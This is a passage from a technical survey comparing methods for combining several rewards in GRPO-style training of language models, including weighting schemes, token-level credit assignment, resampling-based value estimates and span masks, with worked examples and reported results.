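| Summed GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
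| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with GDPO and the conditioned reward raised the model's accuracy on AIME, which no run with the plain length reward did. On the four other maths benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points compared with plain GDPO. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the conditioned reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

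Some of the accuracy gain may come from extra weight on correctness. Once almost every answer is within the limit, the conditioned length reward is nearly identical to the correctness reward, so the policy is rewarded twice for a correct answer. But a wrong answer gets the same length reward whether it is short or long. This probably explains why overlong answers returned mostly on AIME, the hardest test, and stayed at 1.4% on the easier MATH problems.

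### Adjusting the weights during training

Several methods keep GDPO's separate normalisation but multiply each reward's advantage by a factor c_k that they recompute at every step:

$$A=\sum_k c_k\,w_k\,A_k$$

Here w_k is the developer's weight and A_k is the normalised reward. In GDPO, c_k is always 1. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets it in proportion to the reward's standard deviation within the group. SAW, from He and colleagues, uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. SA-MRPO, from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a reward less weight as its batch average s_k, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches 1. DARA, from *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, gives more weight to a reward that varies in only a small share π_k of the groups.

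To see how much these choices matter, suppose that eight of the 16 answers in a group are correct and one of the correct answers is overlong. The advantages in the table are calculated with equal developer weights and the same success rates throughout the batch. They don't include any final rescaling over the batch, so they should be compared within a row.

| Method | Factor c_k | Correct and short | Correct but overlong | Wrong but short |
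| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed GRPO | does not apply | +1.13 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| GDPO | 1 | +1.26 | −2.87 | −0.74 |
| DVAO | σ_k / Σσ | +0.76 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| SAW | 2 × CV_k / ΣCV | +1.70 | 0.00 | −1.48 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | (1 − s_k)^γ | +0.63 | +0.11 | −0.56 |
| DARA, symmetric version | √(π_max / π_k) | +1.32 | −3.83 | −0.68 |

Given the same two rewards with the same weights, GDPO strongly discourages the correct but overlong answer, SAW neither encourages nor discourages it, and SA-MRPO slightly encourages it.

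**DVAO** largely undoes GDPO. Each normalised reward contains a division by σ_k, and the factor multiplies by σ_k again, so the two cancel:

$$A^{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k-\operatorname{mean} r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

DVAO's numerator is the centred weighted sum of the rewards, as in summed GRPO. Responses with equal totals therefore get equal advantages again, which is why two entries in DVAO's row are the same. In the earlier two-response example, winning on one reward again gives the same advantage as winning on both. DVAO instead changes the divisor to the sum of the rewards' standard deviations. This sum stays large when the rewards offset one another, so a small difference between totals no longer becomes a large advantage. Small fluctuations in a saturated reward also stay small.

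Jiang and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy across five maths benchmarks with DVAO, 39.0% with summed rewards and 13.4% with GDPO. The GDPO run evidently broke down, since the model scored 25.8% before this training. Separate normalisation alone can't be the reason, because GDPO without its batch step reached 38.8%. Others have not consistently reproduced DVAO's lead. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* reports a rerun on tool calling in which DVAO trailed GDPO by 1.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led by 0.6 at 3 billion.

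For 0-or-1 rewards, the coefficient of variation in **SAW** exactly offsets the magnified penalty for a rare failure if the group's success rate matches the batch's. The penalty for a failure is then the same for every reward, but rare successes still get extra weight. SAW uses only each reward's mean and standard deviation, and it added less than 3% to the time per training step. One weakness is that the coefficient depends on where zero falls on a reward's scale, so adding a constant to every score changes the weights.

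In tests by He and colleagues, adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Zhai and colleagues tried the same combination on writing database queries, with three rewards. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and rose from 71.6% to 72.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 1.4-point fall was smaller than the 1.7-point standard deviation between GDPO's own runs, so we can't tell from this test whether SAW helps or hurts at that size.

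**SA-MRPO** most directly addresses the problem of an easy reward. When the exponent γ is 0.75, a reward that 15 in 16 responses earn keeps an eighth of its weight, while one that half of them earn keeps 59%. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which a response's advantage changes sign. For the correct but overlong answer above, it is 0.65, so training discourages the answer when γ is lower and encourages it when γ is higher.

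Wang and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of these methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a correctness reward and a length reward that fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over four maths benchmarks, with standard deviations between training runs. It includes GD²PO, which filters out responses whose rewards give advantages of opposite sign.

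| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| Summed GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 508 |
| GD²PO | 39.5 ± 0.8% | 478 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 856 |

SAW and SA-MRPO were the most accurate of the trained models, but their answers were about 75% longer than GDPO's, so much of their lead may come from a different balance between accuracy and brevity. Longer answers alone were not enough, since summed GRPO's were almost the same length and its accuracy was the lowest. Wang and colleagues chose γ after trying several values on this task, while SAW and DVAO have no comparable setting to tune. SA-MRPO roughly matched the untrained model's accuracy with 39% of the tokens, which is still useful.

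However, a low average doesn't always mean the policy can improve. If many of the training problems are too hard for the model, correctness keeps a high weight even after the model has learned all it can.

**DARA** starts from a different imbalance. After normalisation, the squared advantages of a reward add up to the same total in every group where that reward varies, and to zero where all responses tie. A reward's total over the batch then depends only on how many groups it varies in. For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both outcomes is

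$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

A pass/fail reward with a 5% success rate varies within about 19% of groups of four and 56% of groups of 16. DARA weights the rewards to even out their total squared advantages. Because the totals are sums of squares, a reward that varies in a quarter as many groups as the most frequently varying reward gets twice the weight, unless that exceeds a cap.

*Make Sparse Rewards Count* tests this explanation by changing the group size while keeping 2,048 responses per step. As the formula predicts, the tool-calling models learned the format sooner with larger groups. With its standard settings, DARA brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model's format reward to 0.8 in 14 to 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO. Final accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points at either size. Adding a third reward, for keeping the reasoning to 16 words, reduced correct formatting from 97.1% to 94.4% with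 GDPO but only from 97.6% to 97.4% with symmetric DARA.

When the policy has nearly mastered a reward, DARA increases that reward's weight, while SA-MRPO reduces it. DARA does this because such a reward varies in few groups, just as an unlearned one does. The main version of DARA limits the harm by increasing only positive advantages. Even so, its largest speed-up was in maths, where it reached near-perfect compliance with the length limit in up to 65% fewer steps. The length reward already tended to dominate too easily in that setting.

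### Protecting the more important reward

None of these factors guarantees that correctness takes priority over brevity. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, have the developer name a main reward and a secondary one. If their advantages have the same sign, the method adds them as usual. If they conflict, the secondary reward can only shrink the main advantage:

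$$A=A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{second}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

The constant α sets the strength of the secondary reward. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bracket never becomes negative. With α = 1, the correct but overlong answer gets almost zero, and a wrong but short one gets −0.75. A final normalisation within the group can shift these values but can't move a wrong answer above a correct one. Unlike the conditioned length reward, this rule still distinguishes between short and long wrong answers.

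Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 53.4% before training, 50.9% after training with GDPO and 59.9% after training with their rule. More answers were also within the limit with their rule than with GDPO (87.6% against 77.6%). The size of the accuracy lead over GDPO is uncertain because two-thirds of it comes from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The lead was smaller on a tool-use benchmark, at 3.1 points.

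*Make Sparse Rewards Count* also describes RVPO. This method combines the rewards with a soft minimum, which emphasises whichever reward is lowest, and it needs no fixed order of priority.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards during training. It also trains one policy that learns what failure on any reward looks like. All the policies share a single language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To generate a token, the software takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for each candidate token and subtracts a multiple of the failure policy's score. A developer can change the priorities after training by adjusting the weights, but memory and computation during generation grow with the number of policies.

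Liang and colleagues scored models on two sets of science questions by averaging accuracy, correct formatting and the share of answers with both. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 62.7 with their method and 45.0 with GDPO. Most of that gain was in formatting. On the harder set, 81% of answers had the right format with their method, compared with 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33.0% compared with 28.4%. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method led the best alternative overall by 0.6 points.

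This method doesn't direct a reward to particular tokens either. Each reward policy learns from one advantage per response, applied to every token, and the token-by-token mixing happens only during generation.

One version of Yuan and colleagues' method does work at the level of tokens. It uses PPO, with a second network that predicts the two rewards separately at each position, so the rewards can agree at one token and conflict at another. GRPO removed this second network, which is difficult to train. The other methods here that combine rewards give each response a single advantage. When a correct answer is too long, that advantage applies equally to the steps that solved the problem and to the repetition that took it over the length limit.

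## What does it cost to credit the wrong tokens?

If a method credits a token with a reward that the token did not affect, the update becomes noisier, but in the basic policy gradient it stays correct on average. If the method withholds a reward that the token did affect, the update is wrong on average, and extra rollouts won't correct it.

### Why an unrelated reward averages out

Write s_t for the prompt and all the text before position t, and g_t for the gradient of the log-probability of the token sampled there. Averaged over the tokens the policy might have sampled, g_t is zero:

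$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Suppose the policy writes "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and its only parameter is the log-odds of "yes". Then g_t is +0.2 when the policy samples "yes" and −0.8 when it samples "no". The policy samples "yes" four times as often, so g_t averages to zero.

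Now take a reward r_k that does not depend on the token given the text before it, meaning that its chances are the same whichever token comes next. The average of the product then splits into a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k\,g_t\mid s_t]=\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid s_t]\;\mathbb{E}[g_t\mid s_t]=0$$

Sharing r_k with this token therefore adds noise to the update but no bias. The same argument justifies subtracting a baseline. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) applies it to actions with several parts, such as the joints of a robot hand. When the policy chooses the parts independently, the baseline for one part can depend on all the others.

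Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, extended the idea to several rewards. Their method starts from a network of links showing which parts of an action affect which rewards, and it updates each part using only the rewards linked to it. They prove that the update is still correct on average if the links are right.

Text is a harder case because a policy writes it in order, and each token can influence everything after it. Wu and colleagues explain in an appendix that the baseline for one part of an action may use only what that part does not influence, which in general means only the earlier parts. A method can therefore safely drop a reward from a token's advantage if the reward was settled before the token appeared, such as the correctness of a finished solution when the policy is writing its confidence. If the reward depends on text still to come, dropping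 it is safe only if the token does not influence that text.

### Ten rewards, one of them relevant

Suppose that a response earns ten independent rewards with the same variance σ², each with its mean already subtracted, and that a certain token affects only the first. The number attached to the token is the sum of all ten, so its variance is 10σ², and nine tenths of that comes from rewards the token had no part in. With N rollouts, the variance of the token's estimated gradient is roughly

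$$\frac{10\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_t^2]}{N}\ \text{ with the sum}\qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_t^2]}{N}\ \text{ with the relevant reward alone}$$

If 64 rollouts give a good enough estimate from the relevant reward, the sum needs about 640. (The formula assumes that the token's effect on its own reward is small compared with that reward's overall spread, which is probably true of most tokens.)

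Ten rewards is realistic, since the instruction-following prompts that Zhai and colleagues used had between five and 13. GDPO's separate normalisation also makes the equal-variance assumption roughly true. The assumption that the rewards are independent is more doubtful. If the nine unrelated rewards always rise and fall together, the variance of the sum is 82σ² instead of 10σ². An unrelated reward can also reduce the noise if it tends to be low when the relevant reward is high for reasons unconnected with the token. Spooner and colleagues' formula for the change in variance has a term for this, which can be positive or negative.

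The tenfold figure applies to one token's gradient and doesn't mean training takes ten times as long. Wu and colleagues tested their baselines on a task in which the policy must match a hidden list of numbers and the reward is the negative of the total squared error. With 2,000 numbers, nearly all the variation in the reward comes from numbers other than the one being adjusted. Their baseline nevertheless cut training iterations by only 11%, from 672 to 596, and with 12 numbers it made no difference. It had to learn the effects of 2,000 numbers from 150 samples per iteration, so it probably removed only part of the noise.

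Spooner and colleagues tried a similar task with 1,000 numbers, using a factored policy gradient that gave each number only its own error as a reward. Without a baseline, the ordinary policy gradient was stable only at a very low learning rate. The factored version learned faster and more consistently across ten random seeds, with almost the same amount of computation per step. The ordinary method also improved with a learned baseline of the kind Wu and colleagues proposed, but then ran more than 100 times slower.

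### Where GRPO departs from the derivation

The result holds exactly for the plain policy gradient. GRPO adds group normalisation, clipping and averaging over response length, and each of these can stop an unrelated reward from cancelling out.

Group normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on every reward. For example, a group might have two responses, of which only the first earned the reward that a token affects. Each response also has a one-half chance of earning a second, unrelated reward. The table shows the first response's advantage in the four equally likely cases.

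| Who earns the unrelated reward | Totals | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 and 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| First response only | 2 and 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Second response only | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 and 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| With no unrelated reward | 1 and 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the unrelated reward leaves the first response's average advantage at +0.5. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the unrelated reward lowers that average from +1 to +0.75, so sharing the reward weakens the signal as well as adding noise. GDPO avoids this loss, at least before its batch step, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. The unrelated reward then adds zero on average, and the first response keeps its average of +1.

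Clipping can matter from the second update on a batch. An unrelated reward can change the sign of the total advantage, which determines whether the upper or lower clipping limit applies. The upward and downward errors from that reward then no longer cancel exactly.

Length averaging divides each token's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose a response has already earned a format reward worth an advantage of +1, and the next token leads to either a 100-token response or a 400-token one. The format reward reinforces that token with a weight of 1/100 in the short response and 1/400 in the long one, although the token cannot affect the format reward. The update therefore favours the short response. If the response had already lost the reward, the advantage would be negative and the update would favour the long response. Dividing by a constant instead of the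 response's length removes this effect.

### What happens when a token loses a reward it affected

Suppose a policy writes a plan and then a program. It chooses plan A and plan B equally often. Programs written from plan A pass their tests 80% of the time, and programs written from plan B pass 30% of the time. If the parameter is the log-odds of plan A, g_t is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average push from the test reward is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) = +0.125 towards plan A.

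If the training method applies the test reward only to the program, this push disappears. The policy can still learn to write better programs for each plan, but it does not learn to prefer plan A. Suppose a brevity reward does apply to the plan, and plan B earns 0.2 more of it on average. The push towards A is +0.075 when both rewards apply to the plan but −0.05 when only brevity does, so in the second case training moves the policy towards the worse plan. More rollouts make the estimate of this push more precise but do not correct its direction.

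Dropping a reward can still be worthwhile if the token's effect on it is small. Let b be the average push from a reward and v the variance that it adds with a single rollout. Keeping the reward adds v/N to the expected squared error of the gradient estimate, while dropping it adds b², so dropping it helps only when

$$N<\frac{v}{b^2}$$

For the two plans above, v/b² is about 3, so the reward is worth keeping in any group of realistic size. If the plans succeeded 55.5% and 54.5% of the time, v/b² would be about 9,900, and dropping the reward would give a better estimate in almost any single update. Keeping the reward becomes more favourable over many updates, because the noise it adds partly averages out while the bias from dropping it stays in the same direction.

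Spooner and colleagues found a case in which accepting some bias improved training. They trained a policy to control the traffic lights on a grid of nine intersections and credited each light only with rewards from the streets touching it. A light also affects traffic further away, so this biased the update. The policy still learned faster than with the full reward, and its final performance was better. They suggest that with a fixed learning rate, a noisy gradient keeps the policy moving around the best solution, while a more precise one lets it get closer. On a larger grid, performance fell steadily as they included rewards from more distant lights.

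A traffic light's effect on other streets probably weakens with distance. We can be less sure that effects weaken with distance in text, because a misread condition in the first line of a solution can make the last line wrong.

### Estimating credit by resampling

Studies with a single reward show the benefit of better credit assignment without noise from other rewards. Even with one reward, when a solution is correct, GRPO also reinforces the steps that made no difference.

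The alternative is to estimate the value V(s) of a partial response, meaning the expected reward if the policy carries on from there. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the chance of success. The advantage of a step is then the change in value it brings about:

$$A_{\text{step}}=V(\text{text up to the end of the step})-V(\text{text before the step})$$

If the policy would solve a problem 40% of the time from just before a step and 90% of the time from just after it, the step gets an advantage of +0.5, even if this response later goes wrong.

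*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated these values by resampling. From the end of each reasoning step, the policy writes nine new continuations, and their average reward is the estimate. The update uses only the original responses, not the continuations. The estimate is correct on average for any number of continuations, but with nine its standard deviation can be as high as 0.17.

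VinePPO changes nothing in PPO except the source of the values, so the comparison between the two isolates credit assignment. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems and measured how soon VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy:

| Model | Reduction in training steps | Slowdown per step | Reduction in total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1B | 9 times | up to 5 times | 3.0 times |
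| 7B | 2.8 times | up to 2 times | 1.51 times |

VinePPO also had higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both datasets, with a larger lead on the harder one. It was more accurate than PPO for a given amount of drift from the starting model, and its performance suffered less when sampling was more random. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the number of continuations from one to three and then nine on the smaller model, accuracy rose each time. Each training step was slower, but training took less time overall.

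Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well PPO's second network predicts these values by comparing its predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model with averages over 256 continuations. The network came within 0.05 of those averages for at most about 65% of steps, while the resampled estimates did so for 70% to 90%. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. Yet it had scored well, at 0.7 to 0.9, on a standard check of how much of the variation in rewards it explained. The version of Yuan and colleagues' method that uses such a network to predict two rewards could have the same weakness.

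Resampling would also work with several rewards. Every verifier could score the same continuations, which would show how each step changes each expected reward. Nobody would have to decide in advance which tokens a reward depends on. But resampling requires generating a lot of new text, because a long response has many steps and each step needs its own set of continuations.

### Fewer and larger segments

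Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, reduced this computation by estimating values at fewer points. Their method, SPO, ends a segment after every five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, where the reasoning could have gone another way. It samples nine continuations at each boundary. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. SPO was also more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Ending segments after every two low-probability tokens improved accuracy slightly, and ending them after every 100 reduced it a lot.

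However, better advantages may explain only a small part of SPO's lead over GRPO. SPO updates only the low-probability tokens. When Guo and colleagues added this restriction to ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, which closed most of the 11-point gap without any resampling. When they removed it from SPO, accuracy fell by 1.7 points. They suggest that the restriction directs credit to the tokens that matter and reduces overfitting. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would help separate these explanations, and some studies with several rewards have included such a control.

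For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues sampled responses as a tree. The policy writes six openings and continues each in six ways, then does the same again, which gives 216 complete responses. The value of a branch is the average reward of the responses that grow from it, and its advantage is the difference from its siblings. Unlike VinePPO's continuations, all these samples can also serve as training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had the following accuracy on 500 competition problems:

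| Limit on length at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| About 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| About 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the token limit was ample, SPO led GRPO by 0.8 points. The model had mainly learned to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from learning to solve more problems. Training used limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens, which encouraged shorter reasoning under both methods, and SPO shortened it more effectively.

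Other tree methods have had mixed results. In *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026) start new branches where the likely next tokens differ most in meaning, and use the change in value between branching points as the advantage. They measured how often at least one of eight answers was right, averaged over four maths benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% with their method and 49.6% with GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% with their method and 48.5% with GRPO, while two earlier tree methods scored below GRPO, at 46.1% and 47.9%. Zhao and colleagues also changed how the policy explores, penalised long solutions, and reported the best test score from any point in training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of credit assignment alone.

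### Credit without extra samples

Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words, so the value of a shared opening can be estimated without generating more text. *LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) does this to train models that answer questions about speech or translate it. It samples eight responses, as GRPO would, and picks up to two positions where some response contains a surprising token. It then groups responses whose text is identical up to such a position and uses their average reward as the estimated value of that opening.

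Suppose four of eight responses succeed. Four of the eight share the same opening, and three of those succeed, so the value of the opening is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the whole group. LEAF gives the shared opening +0.25 before a final normalisation, even in the one response that failed. The rest of that failed response gets −1.25, and the rest of each of the three successful ones gets +0.75. GRPO would discourage the opening in the failed response along with everything after it.

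Gerogiannis and colleagues compared LEAF with GRPO on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the same number of rollouts and trainable parameters. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, was 1.9 to 8.7 points higher with LEAF in every matched comparison. On question answering, LEAF also improved the worst tenth of answers. With a 2-billion-parameter model, a training step took 8.4 seconds with LEAF and 12.5 with GRPO, mainly because LEAF's responses became shorter.

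Allowing more than two boundaries lowered BLEU from 43.9 to 39.4 with four and 41.2 with eight, though each figure comes from a single training run. Guo and colleagues had found that shorter segments helped slightly. The results probably differ because SPO uses more samples per estimate. It draws nine new continuations at each boundary, while a subgroup in LEAF may contain only two responses.

The reward can also be too noisy for fine-grained credit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue this for training on human preferences, where a reward model gives one uncertain score to a whole response. Their method deletes words from each sentence, measures how the score changes, and uses the results to divide the reward among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits. These shares are never negative, so they change how strongly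 the update pushes each token but not the direction, and a good sentence in a poor response still becomes less likely.

One study trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured stability over three seeds. Early in training, the average change in PPO's objective from one logged point to the next was 0.011 with ordinary training and 0.001 with the study's method. Both reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013 respectively, are larger than the difference between those averages. Late in training, the model trained with the study's method had drifted further from its starting point than the one trained the ordinary way.

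The comparisons of finished models don't clearly favour coarser credit either. When another language model judged pairs of answers, the version that divided the reward only among sentences won 35% of its comparisons with the full method, while the version that divided it only among tokens won 42%. But Chen and colleagues report that training with token-level credit could collapse at higher learning rates. Finer credit may therefore give better answers at a moderate learning rate but make training more sensitive to its settings.

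## How is each reward tied to its own part when the output has marked parts?

Resampling measures how much each step changed a reward, but it needs many extra rollouts. Developers often skip it when the output has marked parts. For example, if the policy writes its solution between one pair of tags and its confidence between another, a short program can find both parts, and the developer decides in advance which reward applies to each.

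### A mask for each reward

The procedure adds two steps to GDPO. Software first finds the tags and records which tokens lie between them. After the usual normalisation within the group, the training code gives each reward's advantage only to the tokens of its own part:

$$A_{i,t}=\sum_k w_k\,m_{i,k,t}\,A_{i,k}$$

Here A_{i,k} is the advantage of response i on reward k, and w_k is the developer's weight. The mask m_{i,k,t} is 1 if reward k applies to token t and 0 if it doesn't. If the mask is always 1, the formula gives GDPO without its batch step.

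Applied to the earlier group of four maths solutions with confidence reports, and subtracting only the mean, the masks give:

| Response | Solution tokens | Confidence tokens | Every token, with summed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: right, confidence 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.26 | +0.76 |
| 2: right, confidence 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.02 | +0.52 |
| 3: wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 4: wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.50 | +0.26 | −0.24 |

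The update now discourages the wrong solution in response 4 and reinforces its honest confidence report. (The baseline for confidence still mixes reports that follow right and wrong solutions, which Blockwise Advantage Estimation tries to correct.)

### Rewards at the end of each segment

The idea of giving different rewards to different stretches of text is older than GRPO. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained models with PPO and placed each reward at the last token of the segment it judged:

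$$r_t=\sum_k w_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\,R_k(j)$$

R_k(j) is the score of segment j on criterion k, and T_j^k is the position of that segment's last token. When the policy answered questions from supplied passages, one reward model scored the relevance of each sub-sentence, another scored the factual accuracy of each sentence, and a third scored the completeness of the whole answer.

This differs from a mask, because PPO passes a reward back to earlier tokens. A factual error in the third sentence can lower the advantages of tokens in the first three sentences but not in the fourth. The method therefore excludes a reward only from the advantages of tokens that come after the reward is determined, since those tokens can't affect it.

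The clearest test of reward placement used a single criterion, toxicity. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters, to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. These falls add up to the final reward apart from a constant, so the two versions had nearly the same goal and differed mainly in when the model received the reward. The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one final reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, and the text stayed more fluent.

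The question-answering experiment provides less evidence about placement because it compared the three reward models with a single, less accurate model trained on people's overall preferences. That model matched human judgments on 57% of pairs, while the completeness model matched them on 71%. Human annotators preferred answers from the system trained with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and answers from the system trained with the single reward in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

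The rewards still conflicted when each was applied locally. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied more of the passages. When they removed the factuality reward, answers became more relevant but less accurate.

### Stages of reasoning

Two papers from October 2026 use separate group-relative advantages for marked stages of reasoning. In *EchoChat*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter speech model, to reply helpfully to a person's recorded speech. In four successive spans, the model describes what it hears in the voice (perception), infers what the speaker needs (inference), chooses a way to help (strategy), and speaks its reply (response).

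A judging model scores the first three spans. The response span has its own reward for content and tone of voice, combined with a reward for correct format. With four rollouts per prompt, the training code normalises each span's reward separately and applies it only to that span.

The rewards also have gates. The inference score counts only if the perception score reaches a threshold, and the strategy score counts only if both earlier scores do. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a group has these scores:

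| Response | Perception | Inference | Inference after the gate | Advantage of inference tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.51 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.17 |

The gate is meant to stop a plausible inference from making up for a misheard emotion. With separate advantages, however, it penalizes the wrong tokens. The inference tokens of response 3 get the lowest advantage in the group because of a mistake in the perception tokens before them. The perception tokens' advantage reflects only their own score, not the inference reward lost through that mistake.

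Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 recordings by actors. A judging model scored each stage out of 10, with inference and strategy counted together as reasoning. All the trained versions in this table also had the format reward.

| Training | Perception | Reasoning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.81 | 6.75 | 8.64 |
| Reasoning rewards, one advantage | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.40 |
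| Reasoning rewards, separate advantages | 8.20 | 8.44 | 8.49 |
| Response reward | 7.87 | 7.30 | 9.23 |
| All rewards, one advantage | 8.15 | 8.15 | 9.18 |
| All rewards, separate advantages | 8.23 | 8.43 | 9.26 |

Separate advantages improved all six comparable scores, but only by 0.08 to 0.28 points, and the table gives no variation between runs. Most of the overall improvement came from reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. Separation had a larger effect on how often errors carried over from one stage to the next, with a rate of 0.33 for a single advantage and 0.21 for separate ones.

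The version trained on the response reward alone gained more than a point in perception score, although no reward measured perception directly. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, but it suggests that a reward for the final response can also improve the earlier stages. A strict mask removes that signal, and in EchoChat the direct perception reward has to replace it.

### Limiting credit when the whole response is poor

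*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds back some information about the whole response. It trains a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that reads a conversation, looks at images of the speaker and writes a supportive reply. Five scores cover the model's description of the images, its understanding of the emotion and of the situation, its choice of strategy, and the final reply. Each score applies to the matching span.

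FACES replaces the usual normalisation with ranks. In a group of four without ties, the responses get +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on each score. Ranks make the five scores comparable, although a gap of 0.01 then counts as much as a gap of 0.5.

The method also calculates a total reward R_i for each response. This is the average of the three understanding scores, multiplied by the strategy score and by the reply score, so a bad strategy or reply pulls the total down whatever the other scores are. Positive advantages are then multiplied by

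$$g_i=0.1+0.9\,\frac{R_i}{R_{\max}}$$

where R_max is the highest total in the group. Suppose a response has the best image description but only a fifth of the highest total. Its factor is 0.28, so the description's advantage falls from +1.5 to +0.42. Negative advantages stay as they are, and the worst description in a group gets −1.5 even if the reply that follows is excellent. Within each span, the last five tokens get the full advantage and earlier ones get 80% of it, on the reasoning that a span's conclusion tends to come at its end.

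Ren, Wang and colleagues compared the result with FIRES, an earlier system for the same task. With replies cut to 15 words, human annotators preferred FACES in 75.3% of cases and FIRES in 14.0%. The two systems have different rewards as well as different credit assignment, so the ablation is a better guide to the effect of the spans:

| Training | METEOR (higher is better) | Empathy difference (lower is better) |
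| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with format and reply rewards | 18.05 | 0.441 |
| FACES without span-level credit | 18.59 | 0.490 |
| FACES | 20.62 | 0.364 |

METEOR measures similarity to a reference reply, and the empathy measure compares the two replies' scores for empathy. Without span-level credit, the more elaborate reward did worse than plain GRPO with two rewards on empathy and on three of the paper's four other automatic measures. Extra rewards may therefore help only if they are applied to the right tokens. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the masks from that of the ranks and the limit on positive credit.

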